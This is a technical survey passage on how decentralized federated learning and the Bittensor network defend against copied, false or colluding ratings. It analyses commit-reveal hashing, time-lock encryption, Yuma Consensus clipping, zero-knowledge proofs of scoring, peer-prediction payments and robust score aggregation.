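A salt does not prevent copying. C can repost F's digest as its own without knowing the ranking. When F reveals the list and the salt, C reveals the same two things, and its hash matches. *Secrets, Integrity and Imitation* describes a blockchain voting program in which security auditors found this flaw, which let one voter copy another's ballot without seeing it. In TPFed, C would get a plausible ranking without testing anyone, and F's opinion would count twice. An attacker with fifty accounts who expects F to rank one of them highly could make F's opinion count 51 times.

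C's signature would not expose the trick, because C really did post the digest. The usual repair is to put the author's identity inside the hash. CodeHawks' *Weak Commit Hash Scheme (Front-Running Risk)* (2025), a review of a rock-paper-scissors game on a blockchain, recommends this for players' moves. Another finding on the same game, CodeHawks' *Replay Attack Vulnerability in Commit Phase* (2025), is that players could reuse a move and salt from an earlier game, because the hash contained nothing specific to the current one. The equivalent for rankings is a round number. A sound commitment would therefore be

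Hash(round number, author's identity, salt, ranking)

If C now copies F's digest, C has to reveal a message containing F's identity, and the other peers reject that message. The round number stops C from reusing one of its own old digests, though C can still put an old ranking in a new commitment.

A peer can also commit to a ranking and never reveal it. If its announcement has not appeared by TPFed's deadline, the others skip its data for that round. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the ledger has no finer penalty than exclusion. An attacker with one account can therefore reveal either the ranking it committed to or nothing. With several accounts, it can commit to different rankings, read the honest peers' rankings, and then reveal whichever of its own suit it best. A deposit that peers lose if they stay silent would discourage this, but it would also punish a hospital with a bad connection.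 Bittensor, the subject of the next section, removes the choice of whether to reveal by using time-lock encryption, which lets others open a message after a set time.

### TPFed's answer to collusion

None of these repairs stops collusion, because colluders can agree on their rankings before anyone commits. Li and colleagues accept this and use the ranking score only to find candidates. Once H has a candidate's predictions, it computes a final weight:

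final weight = V · w · exp(−λL)

V is the result of the similarity check, w is the weight H used to choose the neighbour, L is the loss H just measured, and the constant λ sets how much the loss counts. WPFed did not have this step.

How well this works depends on λ. Suppose D has used its friend's false ranking and its copied code to get into H's neighbourhood with w = 0.33, and has somehow passed the similarity check. A is also in the neighbourhood, with w = 0.28. For each patient, A assigns a probability of 0.8 to the actual outcome, while D, which reverses its answers, assigns 0.1. D still has 13% of the two peers' combined weight when λ = 1, but less than 0.01% when λ = 5.

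Li and colleagues conclude that collusion can affect which candidates H considers but cannot corrupt the model update. Their formula doesn't fully support this, because the final weight still includes w, which includes the ranking score. If two neighbours have equally good codes and losses, and colluders have raised one's score from 0.2 to 1, that neighbour gets five times as much influence as it should. H could avoid this by leaving the score out once it has its own measurement. But when H's test is small, that measurement is noisy, and honest rankings would add useful information.

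### Crowding out good partners

The final weight also can't help H learn from a good partner it never contacted. H has a fixed number of places for neighbours, and every colluder that gets in takes one. With ten places, H can discard one bad neighbour and still learn from nine, but if colluders hold all ten and H discards them, it trains alone in that round.

Crowding out can be severe in peer sampling, where each computer in a large network keeps a short list of others to contact and updates it by exchanging entries. Dishonest computers recommend only each other. *AUPE* (Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Réveillère, 2026) reports that under BRAHMS, a protocol designed to resist this, dishonest computers take 71% of the places on honest computers' lists when they make up 24% of the network, and 80% when they make up 28%. These figures don't carry over directly to TPFed, where peers choose by code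 as well as by recommendation and can blacklist one another.

AUPE counts how often each name arrives and corrects for it. A name that has arrived ten times as often as the rarest one is a tenth as likely to enter the pool from which a computer fills its list. In simulations with 10,000 computers, some of them with trusted hardware, attackers who made up 26% of the network ended up with about 26% of the places in these lists. The correction suits peer sampling, where every name should be equally common and a very common one is therefore suspicious. TPFed could not simply adopt it, because honest peers there recommend the best partners most often, and correcting for popularity would push these partners down along with the colluders.

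Attackers can also prepare for such counts by behaving normally for a long time, so that their counts look ordinary, and then all attacking together. *Hopper* (2026) describes this strategy and names decentralized learning among the uses at risk. In its test with 1,000 computers, the attackers waited 10,000 rounds. A peer in TPFed could earn a good ranking score in the same way. Once it attacked, its score would stay high until new rankings arrived, but H's own test would reveal the bad predictions immediately.

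Another weakness of the ranking score is that every ranking has a top K, even if all the peers in it are poor. Consider a network of 100 peers, 20 of them colluders, where each peer ranks ten others and K = 5. Each colluder lists five other colluders first and then five honest peers. In the worst case, colluders fill all ten places in every honest peer's ranking. Each colluder then appears in 40 honest rankings on average, and in the top five of 20 of them. Five other colluders also rank it in their top five, so its score is 25/45, or 0.56. Honest peers appear only at the bottom of the colluders' rankings, so they score zero. If scores depend only on the latest rankings, nobody will choose an honest peer in the next round either.

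Some random exploration would break this circle. If each honest peer filled one of its ten places at random, it would usually find another honest peer and rank that peer above the colluders. About 41% of the rankings that include an honest peer would then put it in the top five, compared with 52% for a colluder, so honest peers with similar codes could win places again.

A complete takeover would be hard. Each account posts only one code at a time, and that code cannot be close to everyone's. A large γ therefore protects most peers from colluders with inflated scores, though it also rewards forged codes. H can also blacklist colluders whose predictions don't fit their codes.

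### Accuracy and cost

Li and colleagues compared TPFed with training alone and with six other systems. They used the same digits and medical recordings as in WPFed, and added CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. They also ran TPFed without the rankings and without the codes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Data | Training alone | Best other system | TPFed | Without rankings | Without codes |
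|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.7 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| Heart recordings | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.9 | 92.3 | 92.2 |
| Brain recordings | 83.7 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 83.3 | 83.7 |
| Photographs | 42.1 | 48.5 | 53.0 | 49.9 | 51.0 |

TPFed did best on all four datasets, though its lead on the digits is smaller than the spread in its own results. Removing the rankings lowered its scores by 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points. On the brain recordings, the drop erased the benefit of having partners. These drops give a rough idea of what peers could lose if the rankings became worthless, though false rankings could do more harm than missing ones.

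Removing the exchange of predictions caused the largest drop, between 2.0 and 3.7 points. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that verification is valuable. But peers also learn from the predictions, so verification may explain only part of the drop.

Another set of runs tested late and missing announcements:

| Data | 20% of peers late | 40% late | 20% fail to post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | −0.9 points | −1.3 | −1.4 |
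| Heart recordings | −0.6 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Brain recordings | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.0 |

Li and colleagues call these losses modest, and they are in absolute terms. But on the medical data, TPFed gains less than two points over training alone, and it loses about two-thirds of that gain when a fifth of the peers fail to post. An attacker who withholds announcements selectively might do more damage than random failures.

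With 100 peers, TPFed's overhead per round is 1.25 times that of FedMD, in which participants share predictions through a central server. Its total overhead to reach 40% accuracy is 1.21 times FedMD's, about the same as that of ProxyFL (1.22), a system without a server in which peers exchange small stand-in models. ProxyFL has less overhead per round than TPFed but needs more rounds.

Part of TPFed's overhead comes from reading every announcement on the ledger. In an indexed variant, a program on the blockchain sorts the codes, and each peer retrieves only the 20 most relevant candidates. This keeps the overhead at 1.17 for networks of 20, 100 and 500 peers, but with 100 peers it lowers accuracy on the photographs from 53.0% to 49.4%. The index may also make it easier to crowd out honest peers. If it selects candidates by code alone, 20 accounts with copies of H's code can fill the list,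 and good rankings no longer help an honest peer.

All these overhead figures come from simulations that ran on a single server and left out ledger fees and network congestion. A live system would pay a fee for every commitment and reveal, and wait for the ledger to record them.

### Which experiments test false rankings

No experiment tested peers that knowingly posted false rankings. In the forgery experiment, attackers changed their codes. In the poisoning experiment, 20%, 40% or 60% of peers repeatedly reset their models to random parameters from round 50. TPFed's accuracy hardly changed at 20% and 40% and fluctuated moderately at 60%, while ProxyFL's fell considerably as the share of attackers grew.

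A peer that resets its model is fairly easy to avoid. Its predictions become useless, so honest peers rank it low, and if it posts its true code, that code moves far from everyone else's. Its own rankings can stay accurate because it ranks partners by comparing their predictions with the correct answers, which doesn't require a good model. The experiment therefore shows that honest rankings help peers avoid bad models.

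The runs with corrupted reference data come closer to testing false rankings, because a peer with bad reference data may unintentionally rank its partners wrongly. When 60% of peers had partly corrupted data, accuracy fell by 1.9 points on the digits and by 0.2 to 0.6 points on the other datasets. This suggests that TPFed tolerates many mistaken rankings, but these mistakes don't all favour the same few peers, whereas colluders' rankings would.

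The networks were also too small to show much about crowding out. Under the 2024 settings, each of the ten peers in the digit network had more places for partners than there were candidates, so nobody could be crowded out. Li and colleagues count 35 and 40 peers for the medical data, but they also set aside a fifth of the patients as reference data, which would leave 28 and 32. A direct test would need a larger network in which colluders with ordinary models and acceptable predictions rank one another first. It would measure how many places they take from better partners and how much accuracy the honest peers lose as a result.

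## Bittensor: hiding validators' scores to stop copying

Li and colleagues tested TPFed on simulated peers that had nothing to gain from a false ranking. Bittensor is a live network whose participants earn money according to the scores they give and receive. It also uses a form of commit-reveal to stop participants from copying one another's scores, and its developers have revised it several times since 2024.

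Bittensor consists of subnets, each devoted to one AI task, such as generating text or images. Within a subnet, miners do the task and validators score their work. Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, counted 128 active subnets in March 2026, with up to 256 participants each. The network was then issuing about $1.2 million in new tokens a day. Miners receive 41% of this, validators another 41% and the subnets' owners 18%, so validators together were earning roughly $490,000 a day.

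A peer in TPFed benefits from testing honestly because it learns from the partners it picks. A Bittensor validator usually learns nothing from the miners it scores. It tests them for pay, so it has little reason to test if it would be paid the same without testing. Most miners also sell a service rather than train a model together. A later section covers an exception, the joint training of the language model Covenant-72B, which used a scoring system called Gauntlet.

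TPFed gives every ranking the same influence, but in Bittensor a validator's influence depends on its stake, the tokens that it and its backers have locked up. An attacker who creates a thousand accounts gains no influence unless they have tokens to stake on those accounts.

### From scores to payments

Each validator divides a total of 1 among the miners in its subnet, and Bittensor calls the resulting scores weights. About every 72 minutes, a period called a tempo, a calculation known as Yuma Consensus turns the scores into payments. According to Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, the calculation finds a consensus score for each miner. This is the highest score that the miner received, or exceeded, from validators who together hold at least half the stake. The calculation lowers any score above the consensus score to match it.

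Suppose a subnet has two miners: M, whose work is good, and N, whose work is poor. Validators P and Q have tested both miners, while a third validator, R, is N's accomplice.

| Validator | Stake | Scores for M and N | After clipping | Total after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40% | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Q | 35% | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 |
| R | 25% | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.2 | 0.2 |

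Only P, with 40% of the stake, supports a score of 0.9 for M. P and Q together have 75% and both support 0.8, so that is M's consensus score. For N, only R supports a score of 1, but Q and R together have 60% and both support 0.2, so that is N's consensus score.

Each miner's pay is proportional to the sum of its clipped scores, each multiplied by the validator's stake. N receives 21% of the miners' pay, compared with 36% without clipping. R's lie still helps N a little, but it greatly reduces R's own pay. The total of a validator's scores after clipping is called its validator trust, and under the strictest penalty setting, a validator's pay for a single round is proportional to its stake times its trust. P gets 47% of the validators' pay, Q gets 46%, and R gets 7%, though R holds a quarter of the stake.

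In practice, the network smooths validators' pay over time. A new round typically counts for 10% and earlier rounds for 90%, so a single careless round reduces a validator's pay by less than the example suggests. The loss grows to about the amount in the example if the validator is careless round after round.

### Why copying pays

P tested both miners honestly but lost a tenth of its trust because it scored M above the consensus. If P had reported the consensus scores instead, it would have earned 50% of the validators' pay and saved the cost of testing.

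This happens because a validator's scores add up to 1, so the trust it loses equals the amount by which its scores exceed the consensus. Honest validators ask different questions at different times, so each inevitably scores some miners above the consensus and loses trust, while a validator that copies the consensus loses none. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the organization that developed the network, proves that reporting the consensus earns the most in a single round. The proof takes the other validators' scores as given and ignores the copier's effect on what miners earn, which is small if the copier has little stake.

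According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large validators copied by waiting for the other scores to appear and submitting the stake-weighted median, which earned them more per token than any single honest validator. Higher returns attract more backers, so a copier's stake tends to grow.

Bittensor warns that copying lets bad miners stay longer and delays recognition of good new ones. The clipping rule makes this worse as copiers gain stake. If copiers hold more than half the stake and all repeat the last consensus, that consensus can't change. Their stake alone is enough to support each miner's old score, and the other validators hold too little to support a higher one.

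Catching copiers is difficult because honest validators who agree also post similar scores. Opentensor describes two validators whose scores each follow the other's at a different delay, so either could look like the copier. An honest validator with a slow connection could also look like a copier. Opentensor therefore tried to make copying unprofitable without having to identify copiers.

### The 2024 design

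The working paper's procedure resembles the repaired version of TPFed's commit-reveal scheme. Validators post salted hashes of their scores before one deadline and reveal the scores before a second. Each commitment includes the validator's digital signature, which should stop others from reposting it as their own. If a validator reveals nothing, or reveals scores that don't match its commitment, its scores from the previous round remain in effect.

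Here the salt guards against a different attack, in which a copier recognizes a repeated hash. Exact scores for 64 miners, the number in Opentensor's model, are much harder to guess than a ranking of a few peers. But without a salt, a validator that gives the same scores in two rounds posts the same hash both times, so a copier that keeps a list of old hashes and their scores can look up the new scores.

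A validator can still copy when scores are hidden, but it has to use older scores, which hurts it only if the scores have changed since. Opentensor proves that honest testing can then beat copying, but only in a constructed case where something like a coin toss decides in each round which of two sets of scores is right. A copier is therefore out of date half the time. The proof covers single rounds, and real miners don't change at random every hour or so.

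### What the simulation found

Opentensor replayed about 46 hours of real scores and stakes from 30 subnets. It gave each subnet an artificial validator that held 5% of the stake and always copied the latest consensus it could see. It then hid the scores for increasingly long periods, up to 19 tempos (almost 23 hours), and compared the copier's return per token with the median validator's.

Once the copier earns less than the median validator, its backers have a reason to leave. The copier itself may still prefer to keep copying, because if it stopped validating and staked its tokens with an honest validator, it would pay a commission (18% by default at the time) and keep only 82% of the return. Copying stops being worthwhile for it only when it earns less than that.

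On 20 of the 30 subnets, some delay brought the copier's return below the median validator's. Five of these subnets needed a delay of only one tempo, and two needed 19 tempos. On the other ten subnets, no delay worked. The copier's return stayed above 82% of the median on every subnet.

On five of the subnets where hiding worked best, the copier still earned about 95% of the median return. These returns leave out the cost of testing, so a validator that spent more than 5% of its income on testing would have earned more by copying. Hiding scores for more than five tempos made little further difference on most of the 20 subnets. On a few others, the copier's return sometimes rose as the delay grew, which Opentensor could not explain.

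These results describe the network in 2024. Bittensor has since changed its payment rules and its commit-reveal procedure, so the results don't show what copiers earn today.

### Scores that open by themselves

Bittensor (2024) released a first version of commit-reveal on its test network in May 2024. A revised version reached the main network that November, according to Bittensor's *Chain Release Notes* (2024).

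In these early versions, validators had to reveal their scores themselves, and Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* explains how they could exploit this. As with TPFed's rankings, a validator could wait for others to reveal their scores, then reveal its own only if that would raise its trust. Under the working paper's rule, a validator that didn't reveal new scores kept its old ones, so it could compare both sets with everyone else's and choose the one that would earn it more trust.

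The current version removes that choice with time-lock encryption, which Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* announced for December 2024. The encryption relies on Drand, a group of independent computers that jointly publish a new random value at regular intervals. Anyone can encrypt a message for a numbered future value, but nobody can open it until enough of the computers have produced that value, which also works as the decryption key.

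1. The validator's software works out which Drand value will appear when the scores are due to open, and encrypts the scores for it.
2. The software posts the encrypted scores on the blockchain, where the validator can no longer change them.
3. The scores stay hidden for the period the subnet's owner has set. Bittensor's *commit_reveal_period* gives a default of one tempo and a maximum of 100, which is five days.
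4. When Drand publishes the value, the blockchain decrypts the scores and uses them in the next calculation of payments.

No single party, including the validator that wrote the scores, can open them early or keep them closed, which is why Bittensor calls the scheme trustless. But it still depends on Drand. If enough of Drand's computers colluded, they could produce the keys early, and if Drand stopped, the scores would stay locked.

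Validators may also be able to avoid the time lock. According to Bittensor's *commit_reveal_weights_enabled*, the blockchain accepts either time-locked scores or the older salted hashes. Bittensor's *reveal-weights* confirms that validators must open the hashes themselves and that unopened ones expire. Unless another rule prevents it, a validator can therefore use the older method and decide later whether to reveal its scores. Honest validators don't need the older method, since the standard software uses the time lock automatically.

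### What the delay costs new miners

A subnet has a limited number of places, and miners with low scores lose theirs to newcomers. A new miner can't be replaced during its immunity period, which gives validators time to evaluate its work. If its scores are still hidden when this period ends, it can lose its place before those scores count.

Bittensor therefore tells owners to keep the immunity period longer than the delay, and to extend it by the same number of blocks whenever they lengthen the delay. In the 2024 simulation, two subnets needed a delay of 6,840 blocks to make copying less profitable than the median, but their immunity period was only 5,000 blocks. At 12 seconds per block, a new miner there would have lost its protection about six hours before its first scores appeared. Under Bittensor's rule, the owners would have had to raise the period to 11,840 blocks, or more than 39 hours,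 which would also have let useless new miners keep their places longer.

The delay also affects established miners, who find out later whether a change to their system has improved their scores.

### When scores hardly change

Hiding scores stops copying only if the scores go out of date while they are hidden. Suppose a copier reports the old consensus from the example, 0.8 for M and 0.2 for N. If the consensus has since moved to 0.6 and 0.4, the copier's trust is 0.8, and it loses a fifth of its pay for the round. If the consensus has only moved to 0.78 and 0.22, the copier's trust is 0.98, which is higher than the 0.9 that P had after testing both miners honestly.

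Copying therefore stops being profitable only when the consensus changes more during the delay than honest validators typically differ from one another. The 2024 simulation fits this explanation, since copiers tended to have less of an advantage on subnets with high validator trust, meaning that honest validators already agreed closely.

Bittensor acknowledges the problem and advises owners to design tasks that force miners to keep improving. That may suit a contest to build the best image generator, but is harder to arrange for a steady service such as file storage. Rankings in federated learning would have the same weakness late in training, when models have almost stopped changing.

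The working paper recommends commit-reveal only for tasks where the correct answer eventually becomes known, such as weather forecasting. For tasks without a correct answer, it suggests paying for honest ratings through peer prediction, which the next section explains.

### How much copying is left

According to Bittensor's reference page for the setting, commit-reveal is on by default for new subnets, and an owner can switch it off. Bittensor's general guide to the feature still lists the default as off. The network's code contains one update that switched the feature on for every existing subnet except the root network (*migrate_commit_reveal_settings.rs*) and another that switched it off everywhere (*migrate_disable_commit_reveal.rs*), but neither file has a date. The only sure way to know whether a subnet hides its scores is to look up its current setting on the blockchain.

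Some subnets can't use the feature at all, as a developer wrote in March 2026 in the discussion under HudsonGraeme's *BIT-XXXX* (2024), a proposal to change the network. The developer said a more flexible version was planned, which could reveal scores at a chosen block or when a program on the blockchain confirms that a condition has been met.

No published measurement from 2025 or 2026 appears to show how many validators copy or what they earn by it. The closest evidence is a claim by TrustedStake, a company that invests users' tokens in validators and promised in 2025 to avoid copiers. The TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quotes the company as calling the difference in returns between copiers and other validators "negligible". The company credited its own system and the network's defences, but the article gives no figures. Even if the claim is right, copiers would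 still profit more from equal returns, because they don't pay for testing.

### Who holds the majority

Yuma Consensus assumes that honest validators hold most of the stake. If R held 60% of the stake in the earlier example, its scores would become the consensus. M would receive nothing, because the calculation would cut P's and Q's scores for M to zero. Hiding the scores wouldn't prevent this, since R doesn't need to see anyone else's.

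An honest majority may not be enough either. Bittensor simulated networks of 512 participants, 64 of them validators, in which a dishonest group gave its own miners whatever scores it liked. For the honest side to keep 60% of the stake over time, its miners had to deserve 60% of the total score when validators' scores didn't vary at random. They had to deserve 73% when the random variation was large (a standard deviation of 40% of the average score), because inflated scores are easier to hide when honest validators disagree widely.

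Stake on Bittensor has been highly concentrated. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) examined 6.7 million daily records from 64 subnets, covering March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In most subnets, fewer than 2% of wallets together held at least 51% of it. These figures include miners' wallets, which may hold almost no stake, so they show somewhat more inequality than a comparison among validators would. Among validators alone, the top 1% still held a median of 66%.

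Lui and Sun also found that validators' rewards depended much more on stake than on performance. The correlation with stake was between 0.80 and 0.95 in most subnets, compared with about 0.5 for performance. This is partly by design, because the formula multiplies trust by stake. Lui and Sun measured performance by validator trust, which shows agreement with the consensus, so a successful copier would score highly. The correlation between careful testing and rewards could therefore be lower than 0.5.

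They propose ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile of wallets, which in their data raised the share of wallets needed for a majority to about 20%. A large holder could evade the cap by splitting its tokens among many wallets, so the cap would need some way to make splitting expensive. The data end just before a February 2025 upgrade that gave each subnet its own token, and concentration may have changed since.

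### Proving that the scores were computed

Commit-reveal doesn't check whether a validator did any testing. Inference Labs' *BIT-0002* (2024), called Proof of Weights, proposes to check part of this directly with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others confirm that someone ran a calculation correctly without repeating it themselves. The proposal was still a draft in mid-2025, and its discussion remained open in April 2026.

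1. The subnet's owner converts its scoring formula into a form suitable for proofs and publishes a key for checking them.
2. Each validator runs the formula on its records of the miners' work.
3. The validator, or a service it uses, produces a proof that the formula gives these scores for these records.
4. The validator submits the proof with its scores, and the blockchain checks it.

The validator's identity is one of the inputs, so another validator can't reuse the proof. A validator without a valid proof has its clipped scores multiplied by 1 − v, where the owner chooses v between 0 and 1. In a simulation in Inference Labs' *Proof-of-Weights*, a 40% penalty made a copier better off backing an honest validator than copying. Hiding scores had not achieved this on any subnet in the 2024 simulation.

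The proofs are fairly quick to check. For three subnets, a proof covering 1,024 score changes took up to 0.7 seconds to verify and used up to about 22 kilobytes of storage. With 64 subnets and 20 validators in each, Inference Labs estimates that checking would take 597 seconds per tempo, about 14% of the available time. The network now has twice as many subnets, which would double that figure if each still had 20 validators. Every computer that runs the blockchain would also need 16 gigabytes of storage for setup files, and subnet owners would have to rewrite their scoring formulas.

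A valid proof shows that the scores follow from the records, but the validator supplies the records. Inference Labs concedes that a dishonest validator could predict the consensus, invent miners' answers that would produce matching scores, and prove that it applied the formula correctly to those answers. The copier in Inference Labs' simulation had no valid proof, so the result doesn't cover this attack.

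Inference Labs therefore suggests combining the proofs with hidden scores. For example, a validator could immediately prove that a miner ranks between first and fifth, and reveal the exact scores later. Miners would get quick feedback, while copiers would have too little information to work out the consensus. A validator that never contacted a miner could still invent its records, but it would have to base them on old scores and rough rankings.

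## Rewarding honest ratings and limiting false ones

A rater can commit to a false rating on time, reveal it correctly and still pass every check described so far. Two proposals from early 2026 deal with such ratings without investigating each one. The first pays raters by a formula that should make honesty the most profitable choice. The second combines many scores so that a few false ones have little effect.

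### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Multi-task peer prediction rewards raters for agreeing with each other, after subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance. Two raters who test the same peer carefully will usually agree, but without the subtraction they could also earn the full reward by calling every peer "good" without testing any. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) analyses the method, building on a 2013 scheme by Dasgupta and Ghosh.

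Suppose F and G each rate several peers as good or bad. The system picks one peer that both have rated, a second that F has rated and a third that G has rated. Neither rater knows in advance which peers it will pick. Each then earns

[F and G agree on the first peer] − [F's rating of the second matches G's rating of the third]

where a bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false.

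If half of the peers are good and two raters are each right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, their ratings of the same peer match with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Their ratings of different peers match 50% of the time, so each rater earns 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32 on average. The table compares this with other strategies.

| What the raters do | Agreement on the same peer | Agreement on different peers | Average payment |
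|---|---|---|---|
| Both test and report honestly | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| One tests, the other guesses | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both always say "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One reports the opposite of its result | 18% | 50% | −0.32 |
| Both report the opposite | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Both follow a secret shared coin for each peer | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

Payments for honest ratings shrink when nearly all the peers are alike. If 90% of them are good, the same careful raters earn only about 0.12, because two raters would often both choose "good" anyway. Late in training, when most models are good, the payment might no longer cover the cost of testing.

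### Why the shared coin escapes

Shnayder and colleagues prove that no pair of strategies earns more than honest testing if the ratings are categorical, meaning that when one rater sees "good", the other becomes more likely than usual to see "good" and less likely to see anything else. Yes-or-no ratings are categorical whenever honest raters agree more often than chance. The only other strategies that earn as much as honest testing are those in which both raters swap the labels in the same way.

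The coin can earn more because the proof assumes that raters have no information except their test results. Each rater also receives the tasks in a different random order, so F and G can't agree to say "good" on the first and "bad" on the second. But if they can recognize the peers, they could still coordinate by hashing each peer's account name with a shared secret phrase and saying "good" whenever the digest is even. This would earn them 0.5, which honest raters could match only if they never made a mistake.

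A better formula would not solve this. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) study payment rules that use only the raters' reports and need no prior knowledge of how honest ratings are distributed. They prove that if testing takes effort, every such rule has situations in which all the raters would be better off coordinating on something easier. The rule can't detect whether raters agree because they tested or because they used a shared hash.

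Gao and colleagues propose comparing some ratings with a trusted rater's. Suppose testing a peer costs 0.08, and honest raters and the trusted rater are each right 90% of the time. When the system checks a rating, it applies the same formula to the rater and the trusted rater, so an honest rater earns 0.32 and a coin-follower earns 0. If unchecked ratings earn a flat fee, an honest rater recovers the cost of testing once the system checks 25% of ratings, since 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.08. If unchecked ratings earn peer-prediction payments instead, a group that follows the coin does better than an honest group until the system checks 52%, more than twice as many. They prove that, under similar assumptions, none of the peer-prediction rules they examined needs fewer checks than the flat fee.

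*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) acknowledges that raters often have access to the same easily obtained information in practice, and describes a possible solution by Kong and Schoenebeck. Their scheme also rewards careful raters for predicting what careless raters will report, but it assumes that careful raters can see that information too.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds. The workers soon coordinated on false reports that paid better than honest ones. They were more honest when honesty earned them nothing extra.

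### The formula on a blockchain

*Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, March 2026) proposed using such payments to reward peers for training. In its main example, each peer uses its own model to label a set of public examples instead of rating other peers, and earns money when its labels agree with another peer's more than chance would explain.

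1. Each peer registers an account with a program on the blockchain. The system may require a stake, which here means a deposit, or admit only known participants.
2. The peer trains its model and labels the public examples.
3. It stores the labels elsewhere and commits to them by posting a salted hash of a pointer to the file. The pointer is itself derived from the file's contents, so the peer can't change the labels later.
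4. Once enough peers have committed, a service that produces publicly checkable random numbers selects two of them.
5. These two reveal their pointers and salts, and the program compares them with the commitments.
6. More random numbers decide which examples go into the formula. The program then calculates the payments and sends them.

The hash doesn't include the peer's identity, so a peer could repost another peer's commitment, as in TPFed. But only the selected pair reveals anything, so the copier could open its commitment only if the system happened to pair it with the peer it copied.

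Random pairing also makes it harder for colluders to be matched with each other. Suppose the labels are yes or no, honest models are right 90% of the time, and a share q of the peers collude by all reporting the result of the same secret coin flip. A colluder earns 0.5 when paired with another colluder and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5q. An honest peer earns an average of 0.32(1 − q). Colluding therefore earns more than honesty once q exceeds 39%, or 29% if honest work costs 0.08 per payment.

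Colluders can earn even more if one of them trains a model and the rest copy its labels. They agree with one another every time and with honest peers 82% of the time, so they earn more than honest peers however small the group is. One attacker with fifty accounts could do this alone. A deposit wouldn't necessarily deter the copying, because every copied label could be an honest model's answer, so nobody could prove a violation.

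### A lone cheat against honest peers

The March proposal included no experiments. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, May 2026) tested the formula on fine-tuning language models for general, financial, medical and programming work. In this test, each model parameter was a task, and clients reported whether training had raised or lowered it.

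| What the client sent | Average payment |
|---|---|
| Honest update | About 0.21 to 0.45 |
| 75% honest signs, the rest random | About half the honest payment |
| 50% honest signs, the rest random | About a quarter |
| An update from an earlier round | Lower the older the update |
| All zeros, or random numbers | About 0 |
| Honest update with every sign reversed | About −0.37 to −0.46 |

A free-rider like E in the hospital example would therefore earn less than an honest client by re-sending an old update, though it could still be better off if training cost more than the payment it gave up. Each test compared one client with an honest one, so the results don't show what colluders would earn. Witt and colleagues also argue that honest clients earn the most as long as fewer than half the clients deviate. This holds when dishonest clients reverse their labels. If 30% of all clients do so,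 honest clients that are right 90% of the time still earn 0.13 on average, and the others lose 0.13. It doesn't hold for clients that use the coin, which can earn more than honest ones when they make up 39% of the total.

Non-IID data reduced the payments but didn't reverse them. When five clients held very different mixes of handwritten digits, honest clients earned only 0.039, while a lone client that deviated lost the same amount. If two clients have each seen only a single, different class of example, the payment falls to zero because neither can confirm what the other has learned.

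The calculation takes little computing power, and the amount needed grows in proportion to the number of clients, the number of partners each is compared with and the length of their reports. Witt and colleagues wrote a prototype of the payment program but did not build the full system, and they leave open who would fund the payments.

### Averages that resist false scores

Proof of Quality is a method for networks in which some computers run language models and others, called evaluators, score the answers. The combined score determines what the computers running the models earn. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, compared four ways of combining scores on a scale from 0 to 10:

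- the mean
- the median
- the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest
- a weighted mean, which gives more influence to evaluators whose earlier scores were close to the combined score.

If two honest evaluators score an answer 8 and 7 and a saboteur scores it 0, the mean is 5 and the median is 7. With three scores, the trimmed mean keeps only the middle one, so it equals the median.

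Tian and colleagues had five language models answer 200 questions and summarize 200 news articles, and scored the 2,000 outputs with five automatic evaluators. They measured quality by how many words each output shared with a reference answer. One evaluator tended to score worse outputs higher, and its scores had a correlation of −0.49 with quality. The mean of the five evaluators' scores had a correlation of 0.58 with quality, while the median reached 0.75, about the same as the best single evaluator. The median therefore helped even without an attack, because it limited the effect of an inaccurate evaluator.

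They then simulated attacks in which different shares of the evaluators were malicious, drawing three evaluators at random for each output. The table shows how average pay for the computers running the models changed when four of the five evaluators were malicious.

| Attack | Mean | Median or trimmed mean | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Occasional large shifts, up or down | −2.2% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
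| Lowering every score | −52.1% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Raising every score | +39.3% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

The median did worse than the mean when the attackers all pushed in the same direction. With four attackers among five evaluators, any three evaluators include at least two attackers, who can usually determine the middle score. The mean still gives an honest evaluator some influence. The small changes in the first two rows are weak evidence of robustness, since many individual scores can be wrong in opposite directions and cancel out in average pay.

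An honest majority in the network doesn't guarantee an honest majority in every sample, either. If two of the five evaluators are malicious, a random sample of three will include both of them 30% of the time.

The weighted mean hardly differed from the ordinary mean. An evaluator loses influence only when its score is more than five points from the combined score, and without an attack the evaluators were typically one or two points away. Most weights therefore tend to rise to the maximum. When attackers are in the majority, they pull the combined score towards their own scores, so the weights may favour them.

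Increasing the number of evaluators per output from one to five raised the average total paid to them from 0.94 to about 4 units per output, even though each evaluator's average pay fell to 0.81. The network also had to run five times as many evaluations. Average pay for running the models stayed at about 0.54 units.

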